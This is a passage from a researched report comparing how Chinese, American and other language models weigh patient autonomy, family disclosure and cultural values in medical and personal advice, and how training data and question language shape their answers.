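Only the differences between Llama and the other four models were too large to be chance. Llama-3-8B is small, with about 8 billion weights. The researchers also tested an even smaller Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which answered yes 63.3% of the time. The two small models therefore had the highest and lowest rates of yes answers.

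A yes-rate is a poor measure of a model's values, because a yes may support the patient's wishes in one case and override them in another. Two models can also have the same yes-rate without ever approving the same action. If one said yes only in cases 1 to 23 and the other only in cases 24 to 46, each would have a yes-rate of 38%.

To detect this, the researchers compared the models' answers case by case. They used kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

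κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is how often two models agree, and *pₑ* is how often they would agree if each answered at random at the usual yes-rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two imaginary models above would have a kappa of −0.62.

Pairs of real models gave the same answer 79% of the time on average. Because the models answered yes in a little over a third of cases, chance alone would produce about 53% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.79 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53) = 0.55, which researchers usually call moderate. For individual pairs, kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.83.

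Much of the disagreement came from Llama. All five models agreed on 32 of the 59 cases that every model answered, and in another 13 only Llama's answer differed. The four larger models therefore agreed on 45 cases and disagreed on 14. DeepSeek was the only model to differ in two cases, and Claude was the only one in three, so DeepSeek, the Chinese model, was no more of an outlier than Claude, an American one.

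Models can give the same answer for different reasons. The researchers checked seven cases in which every model answered no, and in two of them the models' main justifications differed materially.

Models can also agree with each other more than with doctors. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of three older American models and five physicians on 44 cases about patient autonomy. In one case, a 79-year-old man with chest pain refuses treatment from an ambulance crew. Agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was 0.73 among the models and 0.77 among the physicians, but only 0 to 0.32 between each model and the physicians' majority answer.

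Some of that gap came from unclear questions. Gemini 1.5 answered yes when asked whether a surgeon could operate on a nine-year-old whose teacher had brought her to hospital. When the question mentioned consent, it answered that her parents would have to agree. After the researchers improved their prompts, each model's agreement with the majority of the physicians rose to a kappa between 0.73 and 0.82.

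### How much weight models give to autonomy

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of Chinese and American models on medical values in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* In January 2026, they gave 50 clinical dilemmas to six American models, five Chinese and one French, ten times each. Twenty-five physicians in the United States answered the same cases.

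In one case, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want doctors to continue all life-sustaining treatment, but several clinicians worry that the procedures are disproportionate. The model must recommend either continuing intensive care or removing the breathing tube and keeping the baby comfortable.

The researchers labelled how each option affects four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). They then estimated the weight *w* that each model gives to each principle:

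log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*₁Δ₁ + *w*₂Δ₂ + *w*₃Δ₃ + *w*₄Δ₄

In this formula, *p* is how often the model picks the first option, and each Δ is how much better the first option serves one principle than the second does, on a scale from −2 to 2. Finally, they converted the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

In their combined answers, the physicians gave autonomy 43.7% of the weight. Four models were further from the physicians' overall profile than 95% of individual physicians were, and all four gave autonomy only 6.1% to 12.8%. Three were American (GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) and one was Chinese (Kimi K2). Gemini 3 Pro, also American, was one of the two models closest to the physicians. If American models simply reproduced American medical values, half of them should not have been outliers for giving autonomy too little weight.

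The shares make the models' choices look more extreme than they were. GPT-5.2's shares were 67.6% for beneficence and 6.1% for autonomy, a ratio of about eleven to one. But if we reverse the conversion that produced the shares, the formula predicts that GPT-5.2 would choose an option that served only the patient's good over one that served only her autonomy about 65% of the time.

The shares also depend on how people label the options. When eight physicians relabelled them, the models' order by distance from the physician panel changed little, but only two of the 12 models kept the same ranking of the four principles. GPT-5.2 also drafted the cases, although physicians rejected more than half of the drafts they reviewed and edited many of the rest.

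Results can also change between versions of a model. When the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, autonomy's share was 12.0%, about double its share for GPT-5.2, and the usual recommendation had changed in six of the 50 cases.

### Whether models adjust to what a patient wants

The cases in that study state what the patient or family wants. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) compared advice with and without such a statement, in a small experiment on GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. One case involved a patient on chemotherapy who had no primary care doctor, and the other a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each model received each case once with no stated preference and once with each of 12 statements, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". Each time, it gave a recommendation and rated its aggressiveness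 from 1 to 5.

Basu calculated three measures from these ratings:

- **Default value orientation** is the average rating when the patient has stated no preference.
- **Value sensitivity** is the size of the change after a statement, divided by 4, the largest possible change. A move from 3 to 1 scores 0.5.
- **Directional concordance** is the share of statements that moved the rating in the expected direction. It covers eight statements and leaves out four, on autonomy and the burden of treatment, that have no obvious link to aggressiveness.

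| Model | Default aggressiveness | Value sensitivity | Directional concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

DeepSeek's default falls between those of the American models, but its ratings changed the most, and always in the expected direction. The paper describes the changes as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but its index values of 0.13 to 0.27 correspond to 13% to 27%. The lower figures seem to come from dividing by four twice.

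DeepSeek's lead may partly reflect its default rating. A rating that starts at 3 can move two points either way, but one that starts at 2 can fall by only one. In all five of Claude's and Gemini's misses, the rating stayed the same, and four of these followed statements that should have lowered it. For example, Gemini's rating did not change for the patient who put quality of life first, but rose by two points for the one who wanted to live as long as possible.

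Two cases and one run of each prompt are too few to establish a difference between the models, let alone between countries. Nobody checked the models' ratings of their own advice. Three of DeepSeek's 26 replies were unusable. Basu didn't state the DeepSeek model's size but ran it on a desktop computer, so it was probably much smaller than the version in DeepSeek's app.

All four models nevertheless reported taking the patient's values into account whenever a patient stated any. A reply may therefore mention the mother's wishes but give the same advice as it would have without them.

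People don't always state their values outright. *CCBENCH* tested whether models pick them up from earlier conversations. Its 60 invented users belong to six cultures, including Chinese, Vietnamese and Afghan, and differ in which norms of their culture they follow. One might have mentioned deferring to elders, while another shows a preference for deciding alone. Each model read a user's chat history and answered 52 health questions. GPT-5.2 then judged how often the answers suited the norms that the user followed or avoided:

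| Model | Suited norms the user followed | Suited norms the user avoided | Suited followed norms when told them directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.5% | 51.7% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 45.3% | 26.7% |
| Llama 90B | 2.6% | 37.9% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.4% | 46.0% | 23.7% |
| Qwen-3.5 | 6.2% | 43.7% | 0.9% |

The Chinese models were no better than the American ones at adapting to users who followed their culture's norms. Qwen's 0.9% reflects a technical failure, since the model often reasoned at length without giving an answer when given extra context.

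The much higher scores for avoided norms don't show that models understood those users. Even without chat history, the models scored 29% to 47% on these norms, because ordinary advice that never mentions the family already suits someone who wants to decide alone.

These results pool all six cultures, and the judge agreed with human raters only 62% to 64% of the time. The paper also lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the tested models, but its results table has DeepSeek-R1 instead.

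### Consultations written by American models

Real medical conversations are confidential, so developers of medical software often train and test it on consultations that actors perform or models write. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations*, from September 2026, compared such dialogues with real ones. The three models involved were all American. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote new consultations set in India and the United States, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written an existing American collection, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 labelled features such as the doctor's tone.

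| Consultations | Doctor's words per patient word | Doctor's turns that are directive | Doctor's turns that show empathy | Patient's turns that agree without a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, India (Telugu) | 0.79 | 58% | 3% | 72% |
| Acted, India (Hindi) | 0.89 | 62% | 4% | 64% |
| Written by health workers, US | 2.06 | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| Gemini, India (Telugu) | 2.59 | 22% | 41% | 15% |
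| Gemini, India (Hindi) | 2.47 | 28% | 38% | 17% |
| Gemini, US | 2.67 | 24% | 32% | 20% |

In the real and acted Indian consultations, patients talked more than doctors, but doctors gave more instructions and patients questioned them less. Gemini's Indian consultations were much closer to the American ones, even though the prompts specified Indian settings and behaviour.

This drift may be toward the manner of a chatbot rather than that of an American doctor. Gemini's Indian and American doctors both talked more and showed more empathy than the doctors in the American dialogues written by health workers. The study had no recordings of real American consultations, which might have helped to separate the two explanations. It also tested no Chinese model, so it can't show whether Qwen or DeepSeek would write Indian doctors differently.

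How a doctor talks is also different from what the doctor recommends. A model could write a gentle, talkative doctor who still tells the son to keep the diagnosis from his mother.

### What nobody seems to have tested

Limited searches of English-language research archives and the Chinese-language web found no comparison of Chinese and American models on whether a patient's family should hear a diagnosis first, or on who should consent to an adult's treatment. A Chinese hospital or company may have run one without publishing it, or published it somewhere these searches would miss. Chandak and colleagues include end-of-life care among their dilemmas but combine it with other topics.

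Some benchmarks use Chinese medical ethics. *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics* (Jin, Ying and colleagues, 2026) introduces one built from 260 Chinese medical, ethical and legal sources. *MedEthicEval* (2025) tests models' knowledge of ethics and how they apply it in cases ranging from clear violations to open dilemmas. These benchmarks can measure how well a model's answers fit Chinese professional standards, but not whether they match the views of Chinese patients or families, who often disagree with each other about disclosure.

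Studies that compare Chinese and American models on Chinese-language questions mostly test the medical quality of the answers. *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in August 2026 on 30 questions in Chinese about a chest deformity in children. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on accuracy and DeepSeek V4 Pro on relevance. The questions covered topics such as causes, treatment and recovery, but not whose wishes should settle a decision.

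*Comparison of DeepSeek-V3.1 and ChatGPT-5*, a Chinese-language study of bowel cancer that has spread to the liver, is closer to the son's subject. Four specialists rated both models' treatment plans for six imaginary patients, giving DeepSeek 4.87 out of 5 for "ethical safety" and ChatGPT 4.58. But these scores don't show whom either model would tell about the cancer.

### A test of family-first disclosure

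A direct test could use 12 stories, four each about telling a patient the diagnosis, consenting to treatment, and stopping treatment near the end of life. Interviews with Chinese families and doctors offer realistic material. Hu and colleagues' interviews cover joint family decisions, negotiation with medical staff, and changes in what the family tells the patient during treatment. A doctor interviewed by Li and colleagues would seat the patient out of earshot while talking to the family. Doctors in the same study might resist a family's request for secrecy if not knowing the truth led the patient to refuse treatment and put herself in danger. American families and doctors should supply half the stories, so that the test doesn't treat secrecy as a purely Chinese problem.

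Each story would have three versions. In the first, nobody knows what the patient wants, which tests the model's default. In the second, she has said that she wants to know and decide for herself, and in the third, that she would rather leave things to her family. Native speakers would write every version in Mandarin and English, and each would appear with no country label, a Chinese label and an American label. The 12 stories would produce 12 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 216 prompts.

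The test should include the newest comparable models from at least five companies in each country, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Baidu in China, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States. Collecting ten replies per prompt from one model per company would produce 21,600 replies, far fewer than in Haslett and colleagues' survey audit. Researchers should also repeat some prompts in the companies' own apps, where hidden instructions and filters may change the advice.

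Models should answer freely, so that they can also suggest asking her how much she wants to know. Bilingual raters from both countries, who don't know which model wrote a reply, would record three things separately:

- whether it advises telling her now, telling her in stages, asking what she wants to know, or keeping the diagnosis from her
- whether it leaves the final decision to her, the family or the doctor
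- whether it accepts an outright lie or only a delay

Another model could score most of the replies if it first matched the human raters well on a sample.

The same records would give a better measure of sensitivity to the patient's wishes than a model's rating of its own advice. If a model advises telling the patient in 90% of replies when she wants to know, and in 30% when she would rather leave it to her family, its sensitivity is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A model that always advises telling her would score zero, even if its replies mentioned her wishes respectfully.

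Patients, relatives and doctors in both countries should answer the same stories, so that the test can also show whom the models resemble.

A comparison between countries should count each company once, however many replies its model gives. If each of the five Chinese companies' models advised waiting more often than each of the five American ones, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 252. If models from both countries advised waiting only when the question was in Mandarin, the language of the question would be a better explanation than national origin.

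A partial test would take much less work because Chandak and colleagues have published the full replies of their 12 models, including those about the premature baby. Anyone could pick out the end-of-life cases and compare the replies of the five Chinese models with those of the six American ones, though only in English.

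## Models made outside China and the United States

Developers in Europe, Russia, the Gulf and elsewhere have built language models too, and some set out to give them local values. Models from these regions describe political figures differently, but there is almost no evidence on whether they give different personal advice.

### Models built from scratch and local versions

A developer who wants a local model can train one from scratch or continue training a foreign model on local text. The second method costs less, but the model starts with whatever its original developer trained into it.

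Qatar's government funded Fanar, an Arabic system with two models. *Fanar* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes Fanar Star, a model with 7 billion weights that the team trained from scratch on nearly a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Arabic, English and computer code. The team made the other model, Fanar Prime, by training Google's Gemma-2 9B on a trillion more tokens. Google had already trained Gemma-2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, so Google chose nearly nine-tenths of the text used to train Fanar Prime.

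Even a model built from scratch may learn mostly from foreign text. In the first rounds of training, 50% of Fanar Star's data was English and 40% was Arabic. Arabic makes up about 0.5% of the text on the web, compared with 46% for English.

The two models received much the same Qatari data and similar fine-tuning, so comparing their advice would give some indication of how much the American base affects it. The Fanar app, however, uses them for different questions. Its software sends questions about science and reasoning to Fanar Prime, questions about Islam to a system that looks up authoritative websites, and most others to Fanar Star. The son's question about his mother could go to any of the three, depending on whether the software classifies it as medical, religious or personal.

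Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority took the second approach with ALLaM, adding Arabic vocabulary to an English-language model and training it further on both languages to try to keep its abilities in English (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, *ALLaM*, 2024). This training could also preserve values the model had learned from English text.

South Korea's contest for a national model excluded local versions of this kind, although they make up most of the models that South Korean developers publish.

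### Switzerland's written charter

The best-documented attempt to give a model national values is Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. They trained it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, about 60% of them English. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) also wrote the Swiss AI Charter, which is a little over two pages long and draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. Its 11 articles cover topics such as accuracy, preventing harm, group decisions and personal autonomy.

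The charter doesn't settle what to tell the son. Under it, the model should build consensus, which might favour his sisters, and respect "individual and collective agency", which could support either side. The charter also includes a presumption against actions with irreversible consequences, but telling his mother the news and letting her die without hearing it are both irreversible. Under another clause, the model should offer background on medical matters instead of advice on a specific case.

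To check that the charter reflected Swiss opinion, the team asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article. About 88% of them passed an attention check. Among those who took a side, more than 92% endorsed every article.

This is weak evidence that the values are distinctively Swiss. Few people anywhere would object to a chatbot that is accurate and prevents harm, and the team surveyed no other country. Respondents ranked verified facts and sound reasoning first among the articles. They considered collective decision-making, perhaps the most Swiss of the articles, relatively unimportant, along with resolving value conflicts.

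The charter entered Apertus in three ways:

- The fine-tuning data included 226 questions and answers about the charter, out of 4.2 million examples.
- Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, picked the controversial prompts out of a separate set, and the team added more from two existing collections, for a total of about 73,000. American and Chinese models and Apertus itself wrote replies to these. Qwen then read the charter and rated each reply from 1 to 9, and training favoured the higher-rated replies.
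- The recommended standing instructions for chatbots include a summary of the charter. Anyone who downloads the model can leave these out.

Qwen, a Chinese model, helped classify prompts as controversial and rated how well each reply followed the Swiss charter. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that its classifications agreed with 800 human labels 73% of the time. They tested its ratings on replies that Qwen had made progressively worse, for example by adding errors or leaving out parts. A model could pass that test without being able to tell a Swiss answer from a Chinese one.

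Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026, and the charter became the Apertus Charter, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a new final stage of training for the smaller, 8-billion-weight model. The model answers a prompt, and a newer Qwen model reads the answer alongside the charter and suggests improvements. Training then makes the model more likely to answer as it would have if it had been given those suggestions. The 8,354 prompts came from a safety dataset rather than from people asking about their parents or marriages.

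The team released the larger model, with 70 billion parameters, without this stage because its performance in mathematics had worsened in trials. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in settings. The two models therefore have the same charter but were trained on it differently.

An earlier stage, which rewarded general qualities such as helpfulness, had already raised scores for following the charter by 22.5 points for the smaller model and 21.3 for the larger one. When the team later ran the charter stage properly on the larger model, it added only about 2.4%. The charter score probably reflects the general quality of answers much more than any Swiss priorities.

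The published tests don't show whether the charter changes advice. Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote 9,167 multiple-choice questions about Switzerland, including its highest mountain and its insurance rules. They also checked by hand whether the model would endorse dangerous health claims, such as that bleach cures a virus. The benchmarks listed in swiss-ai's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the smaller model's information page, cover cultural knowledge, safety and bias, but not personal dilemmas.

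### Religious and cultural aims in Arabic models

Fanar's builders implemented some of its values outside the model's weights. They fine-tuned the original model for safety and values, and the system also checks every reply for safety and cultural fit. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes a newer version with a filter, FanarGuard, that checks both questions and answers. A separate set of programs handles questions on Islamic topics, including religious law, passages from the Quran and the division of an inheritance.

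With this design, the answer could depend heavily on how a question is worded. A user who asks whether Islam permits hiding a diagnosis may get an answer based on religious sources. If the same user asks only what to do about a sick mother, the general model may answer with whatever default it learned in training. Anyone running that model without the rest of the system would also lose the filter.

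Developers can also change the text a model learns from before fine-tuning begins. *Alignment at Pre-training! Towards Native Alignment for Arabic LLMs* (2024) describes two Arabic versions of Meta's Llama 3. The researchers rewrote 10 billion tokens of Arabic text to fit the values they wanted and trained the models further on the result. They then tested both models on ACVA, which measures how well a model fits Arab culture and values. Bari and colleagues also used ACVA to test ALLaM, while Abbas and colleagues wrote their own multiple-choice test of Arab culture. A model could do well on such tests and still give the son the same advice as an American model.

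It is also unclear whose values an Arabic model should have. Arabic is an official language in more than 20 countries, and Keleg (2025) objects in *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* that developers often treat Arabs as if they shared one culture. Views on a daughter's career, for example, may differ between families in Beirut and Riyadh, and also among families within Riyadh.

### How models describe political figures

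The broadest comparison by region is about politics. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models: six American, four Chinese, three Russian, two French, and one each from Germany, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. None were Indian, Japanese or South Korean. They asked the models about 3,991 politically relevant people from recent history, in up to six languages per model: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish.

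The researchers first asked a model to describe someone, for example "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. This is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, because the first question doesn't ask for an opinion.

The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each of 61 tags, such as support for the European Union. To compare regions, they took each region's score for a tag and subtracted the tag's average across regions, then the region's overall average. A group of models that praised everyone would therefore not appear to favour any cause.

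Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minorities. The two models from Arab countries differed most from the rest and were relatively critical of such figures. Russian models rated opponents of imperialism more favourably, and Chinese models rated critics of China less favourably. American models used in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher than Chinese models used in Chinese did.

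That last comparison mixes the effects of language and origin. The regional averages may too, because each model answered only in the languages it supports. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so a gap could come from how the model describes people or how it rates those descriptions. Two models are also too few to represent the Arab world.

Models from the same country also differed clearly. Google's Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures than Grok, from the American company xAI, and Alibaba's Qwen seemed more internationally minded than Baidu's model. Germany's Teuken, which its developers designed to reflect European values, was distinct from the other models when asked in French or Spanish. That aim may have had some effect, but the study did not investigate causes.

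Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports that the study has since appeared in a scientific journal. Tijl De Bie, a co-author of the study, told Dolan that the effects may be fairly small in isolation but could matter because so many people use these models.

### Models answering as people from 19 countries

Regional differences are harder to find in answers to the MFQ-2, a moral questionnaire. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) tested small and large versions of Llama (United States), Mistral (France) and Qwen2.5 (China). Each model answered 50 times as a person from each of 19 countries, and Münker compared the results with real people's answers.

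The small Qwen model was closest to people overall, with an average distance of 0.82. The large Mistral model was second at 1.04, and the small Mistral model was furthest away at 3.49. The two Mistral models, both French, differed far more from each other than the large one did from either Chinese model, so these results show no common French pattern.

The distances are useful only for ranking the models. Münker calls them mean differences, but the largest, for Llama answering as Japanese people, is 4.34. Two answers on a scale from 1 to 5 can't differ by more than 4, so the figures may be totals over several scores.

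Münker mainly found that the models understate differences between countries. The small Mistral model's answers varied reliably with the assigned country on only two of the 36 statements. Japanese answers were especially hard for all the models to reproduce, perhaps partly because Japanese people give unusually low ratings on this questionnaire.

Neither Münker nor Buyl and colleagues measured advice. Münker tested how well models imitate people from other countries, which is weak evidence of the models' own defaults. And a model's opinion of a Hong Kong politician doesn't show whether it would tell the worker in Shenzhen to go home to her parents.

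### Very little evidence on personal dilemmas

Most of what is known about advice from models made outside China and the United States concerns French models. Chandak and colleagues' clinical test included one French model, which was not among the four models furthest from American physicians. Yuan and colleagues' test of everyday dilemmas included a small French model from Mistral. Its choices were changeable, probably because of its size.

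Two newer studies test models from other countries on related questions. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) tested Mistral models alongside American and Chinese ones, but asked them how acceptable various behaviours are in particular countries, not what someone should do. *UDHRBench* (2026) compared a Fanar model with three American models, but no Chinese ones, on human rights, a subject that overlaps only partly with family life.

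None of the advice studies discussed so far reports results for an Indian, Japanese, Korean or Russian model, though researchers in those countries may have published such results. Asking an American model to play a local person is a poor substitute. For example, the consultations Gemini generated between Indian doctors and patients were rather American.

Apertus would be the easiest of these models to study because its developers have published versions of the smaller 1.5 model from before and after the charter stage. Researchers could ask each version the son's question and see whether that training changes the advice.

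## Training data and the language of the question

Any differences between the advice of Chinese and American models may come from differences in their training text. Further training on Chinese state media was enough to make an American model more favourable to China's government. But American models learn from Chinese text too, and it affects their answers most when people write to them in Chinese. In the two largest studies that varied both the model and the language of the question, the language changed political writing more than the choice of model or its country of origin did. There is less evidence on personal advice, and it is less consistent.

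### How text in one language can carry values

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of Chinese web pages about a parent's cancer advise the family to wait, compared with 30% of English ones. In pretraining, a network would learn that "wait" is more likely to follow a Chinese question than an English one, even if nobody at the company intended this.

A language model keeps languages only partly separate, because it uses the same weights for all of them. What it learns about honesty from English text can affect its answers in Chinese, particularly if most of its training text was English.

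English does usually dominate training data. CulturaX, a public collection of web text with 6.3 trillion tokens, is about 45% English and less than 4% Chinese. Companies seldom publish such figures for their own collections, but DeepSeek did in its 2024 technical report on V2, whose training data had about 12% more Chinese tokens than English ones. Haslett and colleagues tested V2-Lite, a smaller model trained on the same collection, and it was one of the 20 models whose answers to the MFQ-2 were closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's. This suggests that the amount of Chinese text does not settle a model's values. Either the Chinese text did not carry the relevant values strongly, or fine-tuning outweighed it.

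### Chinese state media in American models

The best evidence that a country's text can change a model's answers concerns politics. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues started with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping, China's leader. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles.

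About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company that excluded those sites would still collect most of this text.

The researchers tested whether American companies had trained on such material by giving the companies' models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

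To test causation directly, the researchers then trained copies of Llama 2 13B, an American model trained on little Chinese text, on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random Chinese web text. Every copy then went through the same kind of English fine-tuning. When asked about China in Chinese, a copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had weaker effects. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

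The effect was strongest in Chinese. It spread to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, which shares fewer tokens with Chinese than Japanese does. This pattern is consistent with the idea that the language of a question determines which training text most influences the answer.

Since the copies differed only in the added text, the text must have caused the difference between them. The size of the effect in commercial models is less certain. Llama 2 13B is small, and the state media articles were added at the end of its pretraining, where they may have had more influence than if they had been scattered through trillions of tokens.

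Waight and colleagues put 70 questions about Chinese politics to GPT-3.5, a commercial model, in Chinese and in English, and translated each pair of answers into the same language. Nine raters, who did not know which answer was which, chose the one more favourable to China's government. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question in 75.3% of comparisons. On questions that were not about China, they picked it about half the time. When a model judged the answers instead, the figure for questions about Chinese politics was 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

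All four models are American, so having a Chinese developer cannot explain the difference. The comparison does not prove that state media explains it either, because ordinary people writing in Chinese may also be more favorable to China than people writing in English. The Llama experiment makes state media the more plausible explanation, since scripted news had a larger effect than random Chinese text.

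The pattern has held across several generations of models. Messing, one of the paper's co-authors, repeated the main tests and found that every current model still answered more favourably in Chinese. The project's *Model Audit* page covers GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others. When Messing compared nine models in the same language, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. On Chinese politics, a model's origin therefore seems to have an effect that the language of the question cannot explain, and China's censorship rules are one likely reason.

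### GPT and Ernie in two languages

Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang looked at something closer to personal values in a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They gave psychological tests to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Baidu's Ernie 3.5, running each test 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese, according to Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*. Both models changed in the same direction:

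| Task | Answers in Chinese, compared with English |
|---|---|
| Rate statements about loyalty to a group | More collectivist |
| Pick overlapping circles to show how close a person is to family or colleagues | More overlap |
| Explain why someone behaved in a certain way | More weight on the situation, less on personality |
| Judge arguments that are logically valid but have absurd conclusions | More often rejected |
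| Estimate the chance that a relationship will change | Higher |

The researchers told Dolan that these effects are medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. Behavioural scientists usually measure an effect by dividing the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the answers. People's answers vary a lot, so a large effect among people is usually easy to notice. A model that gives almost the same answer 100 times has very little spread, so a gap of a few points can count as large.

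The researchers also asked GPT to recommend one of two slogans for an insurance company, one about "your future" and the other about "your family's future". GPT leaned towards the family slogan when asked in Chinese and the individual one when asked in English, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*. This is weaker evidence about values than it looks, because a request in Chinese suggests that the customers are Chinese, and a good advertising consultant might pick the family slogan for them regardless of the consultant's own values.

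Sun and Wang (2025) challenged these findings in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, objecting that Lu and colleagues had tested only two models, with four to 12 items per task, and had not released the items. With four items, one oddly translated sentence can account for much of a measured effect. Sun and Wang therefore wrote 30 to 60 new items per experiment and gave them to four American and four Chinese models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Ernie 4.5. They found no overall effect of either language or origin. A few models shifted on a few tasks, but no model did so consistently.

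Sun and Wang's replication has a flaw of its own. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, they told the models in both English and Chinese to answer as an average Chinese person. Lu and colleagues had found that this kind of instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so it could have removed the difference Sun and Wang were looking for. But that doesn't explain why they found no effect in their other experiments. Newer models may answer more alike across languages, and Sun and Wang also asked the models to give reasons, which may have made their answers more uniform.

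Differences by origin don't reliably match cultural stereotypes. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) compared GPT-4o with Ernie 4.5, and an American image generator with a Chinese one. The American image generator showed stronger signs of the "holistic" attention to context that psychologists associate with East Asia.

### Separating language from the choice of model

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to give every model the same tasks in every language. In it, 11 models from five countries, including the United States and China, wrote about 14 political and social topics in 16 languages. On each topic in each language, each model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. Software then placed the neutral passages on a line between the model's own passages for and against the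 position.

They analysed the positions with a variance decomposition, which divides the variation in a set of scores among its possible sources. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Take four invented scores:

| | English | Chinese | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Language's average | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The two language averages are each 0.2 from the overall mean of 0.35, so language contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the variance. The two model averages are each 0.05 from the mean, so the model contributes 0.05² = 0.0025. The total variance is 0.0425, of which language accounts for 94% and the model for 6%. Real data also include interactions, as when a language moves answers one way on immigration and the other way on climate change.

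In the study, language and its interaction with topic accounted for 62% of the systematic variance, topic alone for 26%, and everything involving the model for 12%. Language therefore explained about five times as much as the choice of model. The study did not estimate the effect of national origin separately, but origin is one of the ways models differ, so on this measure it should account for no more than 12%.

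Only 12% of the total variation was systematic, so language explained about 7% of the total and the model between 1% and 2%. The other 88% came from differences among the ten prompts in each group. How a person words a request will often matter more than the language they use or the model they ask.

The language effect was also largely the same in every model. The average pattern of ten models correlated with that of the eleventh at a mean of 0.61. Amayuelas and colleagues point out that every model received the same translated phrases, so an odd choice of words in Greek could have shifted all 11. No language leaned the same way on every topic, and the language effect matched the known cultural values of each language's speakers no better than chance.

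The measure may also miss some national differences. It places a model's neutral passages relative to the same model's arguments for and against, so a model whose writing all leaned one way could still look balanced.

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, compared language with national origin itself. They took 60 issues from American and Chinese news and had two American and two Chinese models write letters, reports, stories and other texts about them, with 36,000 prompts per model. Another model, which the researchers had checked against human labels, sorted each text into one of six categories, from entirely positive to entirely negative, plus refusals. The table shows the share that were entirely positive:

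| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 22.1% | 10.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3.3 | 7.0% | 16.7% | 10.7% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 30.2% | 6.1% | 11.1% |
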